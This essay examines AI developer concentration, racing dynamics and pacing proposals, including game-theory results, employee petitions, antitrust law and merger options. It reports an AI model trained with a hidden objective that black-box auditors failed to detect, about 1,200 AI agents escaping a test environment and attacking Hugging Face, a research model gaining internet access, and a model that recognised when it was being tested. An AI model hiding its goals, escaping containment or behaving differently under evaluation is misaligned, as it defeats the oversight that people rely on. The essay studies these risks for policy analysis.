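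According to KSL, METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would therefore probably still need help from engineers, who might reveal the plan. But Anthropic's researchers also described early signs that AI could make such contributions soon.

Competition provides another defense, because Anthropic and OpenAI have models of roughly equal ability and a plotter at one company would face defenders using the other's. This protection depends on the gap staying small. If AI research keeps accelerating, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger difference in capability than it does now. METR's estimate makes that more plausible, but doesn't show that the gap will widen.

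Seizing power can also require physical force, which armies have and chatbots don't. Davidson and colleagues expect military automation to weaken this barrier over time. Governments could slow that by keeping people in the chain of command and buying automated systems from several suppliers.

Government control of developers wouldn't necessarily prevent a coup, since the person seizing power might be the president. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing access to the most capable systems so that no single office controls them, auditing for secret loyalties, and setting rules that stop models from helping with a coup. The audits are more practical when there are few developers.

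An experiment at Anthropic suggests what access auditors would need. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and failed. Someone who secretly gave a model an objective outside an experiment would hide it more carefully, and might also control which records the auditors saw.

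### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 stock market filing shows the internal checks at one leading developer. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

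The structure gives public shareholders almost no control, even if they all vote together. This could protect safety work from investors who want faster releases. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and doing so wouldn't reduce their voting power. Their control ends only once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

The main internal check on the founders is therefore the trust. It can choose directors the founders wouldn't have chosen, which makes the board more independent than Meta's, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. But an amendment can change the trust's power, and if the founders and trustees agreed on a dangerous course, no shareholder could outvote them.

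Formal control can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The staff overruled the directors who were supposed to oversee him. Employees could also threaten to leave if an executive were abusing the company's models, but that threat would be much weaker if AI could do their jobs.

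## Would fewer developers race less dangerously?

Fewer developers would probably race less dangerously, but the number matters less than how close the leaders are and how badly each wants to beat the others. Two evenly matched companies can have as much reason to cut corners as five. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down together, but they have not agreed on how. Competitors would have to be able to trust any agreement, and antitrust law would have to allow it.

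### A race in which caution costs speed

The standard model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has an ability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down:

score = ability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

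A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus the team's hostility, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level. One team considers cutting its level by 0.01. The cut costs it 0.01 whenever it would have won anyway, which is one time in five if there are five teams. In return it wins slightly more often, and each extra win is worth its hostility times the safety level. Teams stop cutting when the cost equals the gain, which happens at:

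safety = maximum ability ÷ (number of teams × hostility)

The safety level can't go above 1, where there is no risk. With a maximum ability of 2 and full hostility, two teams choose a level of 1, while five teams choose 0.4, which makes the risk of disaster 60%. Halving the hostility of those five teams raises their safety level to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%. The maximum ability determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If it is 1 instead of 2, even two fully hostile teams run a 50% risk.

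Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn their own abilities, and finally everyone's. With a maximum ability of 2 and full hostility, the average risk of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Teams race more dangerously when they know how strong they are, because a team that knows it is weak drops most of its precautions, and stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead.

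When everyone's ability is public, the result depends only on the top two teams. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in ability. If the leader is too cautious, that gamble is worth taking. The most caution the leader can afford is:

leader's safety = lead ÷ hostility

A fully hostile rival that is 0.3 behind limits the leader's safety level to 0.3. If the two are level, the leader can't take any precautions without falling behind, however many other teams there are. Having fewer teams helps on average because the gap between first and second place tends to be wider.

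More teams generally mean more danger, but going from two teams to three slightly lowers the risk if teams know only their own ability, the maximum ability is 1, and hostility is below about one-seventh. The best of three teams is usually more able than the best of two, so it can be more cautious.

### Do public rankings make the race worse?

In the model, publishing a ranking of developers can raise or lower the risk. Companies already know their own ability, so a ranking moves them from the second row of the table, where each team knows only its own ability, to the third, where all abilities are public. That raises the risk from 33% to 42% for two teams and barely changes it for five. The increase fits Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the risk rises as teams learn more about each other, which is a reason not to publish rankings. But with a maximum ability of 1 and hostility of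 0.5, the same move lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42%.

Competitors also learn little from rankings of released models, because they can test each other's products themselves. Scores for internal models are more sensitive, but they are also the ones overseers need most. An overseer who doesn't know how large a lead is can't judge how long the leader could pause without losing it. Developers could give those scores to regulators and evaluators in confidence.

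### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's assumptions don't fit today's AI companies. In the model, the race has one finish line and one winner, but the actual median lead lasts about seven weeks, and several companies sell similar AI models at once. The model's teams also choose their safety level once and can't bargain, while real companies can watch each other, make agreements and ask governments to enforce them.

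The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is a bigger problem. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Most were running a research model that OpenAI hadn't released. If an unfinished model can do serious harm, every developer adds its own risk, which is a stronger argument for having fewer of them. For example, if three companies each ran an independent 1% risk of catastrophe per month for 18 months, the combined risk would be:

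1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

One company with the same monthly risk would reach about 17%.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. But some save time, because an accident can force a company to stop work, as OpenAI found.

A later model supports a different conclusion about leads. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. Both players pause if they both fear losing control enough, and both race if neither does. In between, both may prefer to pause but fear being the only one, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up.

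In the 2016 model, a longer lead always lets the leader be more careful, but in the later model, the leader's caution can give the follower a chance to get ahead. This stops happening when the follower comes to think a catastrophe would be worse than it had believed, but cutting off the follower's chips doesn't have the same effect. Sharing evidence of accidents with a rival could therefore do more good than trying to slow the rival down, provided the rival believes the evidence.

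### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of 1,134 signers that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The staff figures below are LinkedIn counts from Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Employer | Signers | Approximate share of staff |
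|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3% |
| Google | 191 | 2% of Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi points out that SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing. The petition had more than 1,300 signatures by August 4, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

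The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The request was modest enough for people with quite different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

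The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

### The cost of stopping alone

A company that stops improving its models while its competitors continue can lose its place quickly. If Anthropic had stopped for six months from September 2026, and its competitors had continued at the industry's usual rate of 14 ECI points a year, they would have gained about 7 points. Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division, which were 5.4 and 6.3 points behind, would have overtaken Anthropic, and Meta would have nearly caught up.

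Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The comparison fits only if a company would rather race even when its rivals stop. Some of the signers seem to want to stop if others do, so their problem is being able to trust that the others have stopped.

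OpenAI has twice paused training alone, but briefly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning and put its next model, Astra, on hold. That pause, in August, lasted about two weeks, in which the industry usually gains roughly half an ECI point. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into that second pause.

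These pauses show that a leading company will stop to fix a particular failure without waiting for its rivals. They were too short to test whether it would pause long enough to lose its lead. Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that competition won in the end. Outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

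### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that went further than the July statement. In a post quoted by Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment research. His plan has three steps:

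1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits, for example on training compute or on using AI to improve AI.
3. Governments, including China's, negotiate wider limits. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that these could include a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors.

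The first step needs no agreement between competitors, and Altman quickly promised to match it. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Governments responded less favorably. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. In the 2016 model's terms, a leader who believes that losing the race means losing everything has a hostility close to 1.

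Verification is another obstacle to the later steps. The New Indian Express notes that Cold War treaties limited things inspectors could detect from a distance, such as missiles and atmospheric nuclear tests. From outside, a data center training a new model looks the same as one answering questions. Companies and inspectors with access to the computers can find out more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference, although separating safety research from capability research is much harder.

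In a follow-up essay, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei doesn't say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

### Four ways to slow American developers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out rules that the US government could impose by itself. The group, which forecasts AI development, calls these rules tentative.

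| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak |
| Older research assistants | Only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
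| Risk ceiling | Each company stays below a set risk, perhaps 1% a month | Relies on assessors' judgment, which companies or officials could influence |

The project would use the pause as a stopgap, then choose either compute shares or older assistants. It considers a well-run risk ceiling the best option but the hardest to prepare.

Required compute shares would change how a company like Anthropic uses its compute. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, so the 70% rule would require it to more than double that share. Only 5% of its compute would remain for private capability research. Companies would have to publish their safety work, so auditors wouldn't have to judge whether it is really about safety. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and have to share the results with its rivals.

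Gan's economic model compares two sources of compute for more safety research, customer use and capability research. It starts from the AI Futures Project's example, in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety early lowers that chance to 51% without delaying any capability. Taking it from capability research instead gives safety work more time but also prolongs exposure to each dangerous generation of models. The percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and should not be read as forecasts.

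America's lead over China limits how long a national slowdown could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The project thinks companies could voluntarily agree on risk levels and lower them gradually, each watching whether the others follow. But it calls such a deal very fragile, since a single company could break it and restart the race.

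### What competitors may agree on

American antitrust law makes a voluntary slowdown risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts use two tests. An agreement that only limits output is illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

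Under antitrust law, a promise by rivals to slow down together looks like a limit on output. An agreement to fund joint safety research, with each company choosing its own release dates, is much easier to defend. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. Companies can generally exchange technical information about vulnerabilities, misuse, incidents and defenses, much as a 2014 government policy statement let them share information about cyberattacks. Discussing release timing, training investment or the pace of development is legally riskier, though any company can still slow down on its own.

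AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei said he wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

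The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because sharing a warning about a flaw is probably already legal, while agreeing to delay a model may not be. But companies have had little official guidance on which kinds of cooperation are legal. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when aicentral examined the question in *The “Safety” Cartel* in 2026. New guidance would help only partly, because it would bind the agencies that issued it but wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

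An agreement among a few developers is easier to reach and monitor, but it also looks more like a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. An agreement that capped capability would give smaller companies time to catch up with the leaders, but one that required expensive audits of every developer could keep them out.

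A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also reach companies that refuse to cooperate. For that reason, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

### Should Western developers merge?

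The most complete way to end the race between Western companies would be to combine them. An ordinary merger would run into antitrust law. By their shares of the five American developers' compute, combining OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the HHI by:

2 × 28.4 × 19.4 ≈ 1,100

US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. Governments would therefore have to organize or approve a combined project.

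Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. Belfield ranks this allied project against private projects and a purely national one:

| What the project should achieve | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
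| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding races, conflict and misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

A shared project would face less commercial pressure to release models early, and it could guard one computing site more strictly than several companies guard theirs. Involving several governments would also provide a check. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it, so no single government could begin one in secret.

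The rankings are Belfield's own judgments. Belfield ranks the allied project last for feasibility. Its closest model is the F-35 fighter program, a partnership of several countries that became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield expected costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars to strain even the largest companies, but that argument has weakened since 2024 because OpenAI and Anthropic now plan spending on that scale.

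Davidson and Hadshar (2024) make the opposing case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They think a merger would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Competing companies give customers and governments alternatives, and they limit what the leaders of any one project could do with its AI. Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure about the expected benefits of merging. Governments could help several companies improve their security without merging them, and a single flagship project would be a more tempting target for spies.

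The effect on the race with China is just as uncertain. The five American developers together had about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so pooling their compute could lengthen the Western lead. But China might see a government-backed project as a threat and race harder. In the 2016 model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by hostility, so doubling both would leave its safety level unchanged.

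Common limits on separate companies, such as the AI Futures Project's compute shares, would slow the race while keeping some of the checks that competition provides. They would also be easier to reverse than a single combined project. Congress could repeal a limit that wasn't working, but it would be much harder to break up a single project once its staff, chips and models were in one place.
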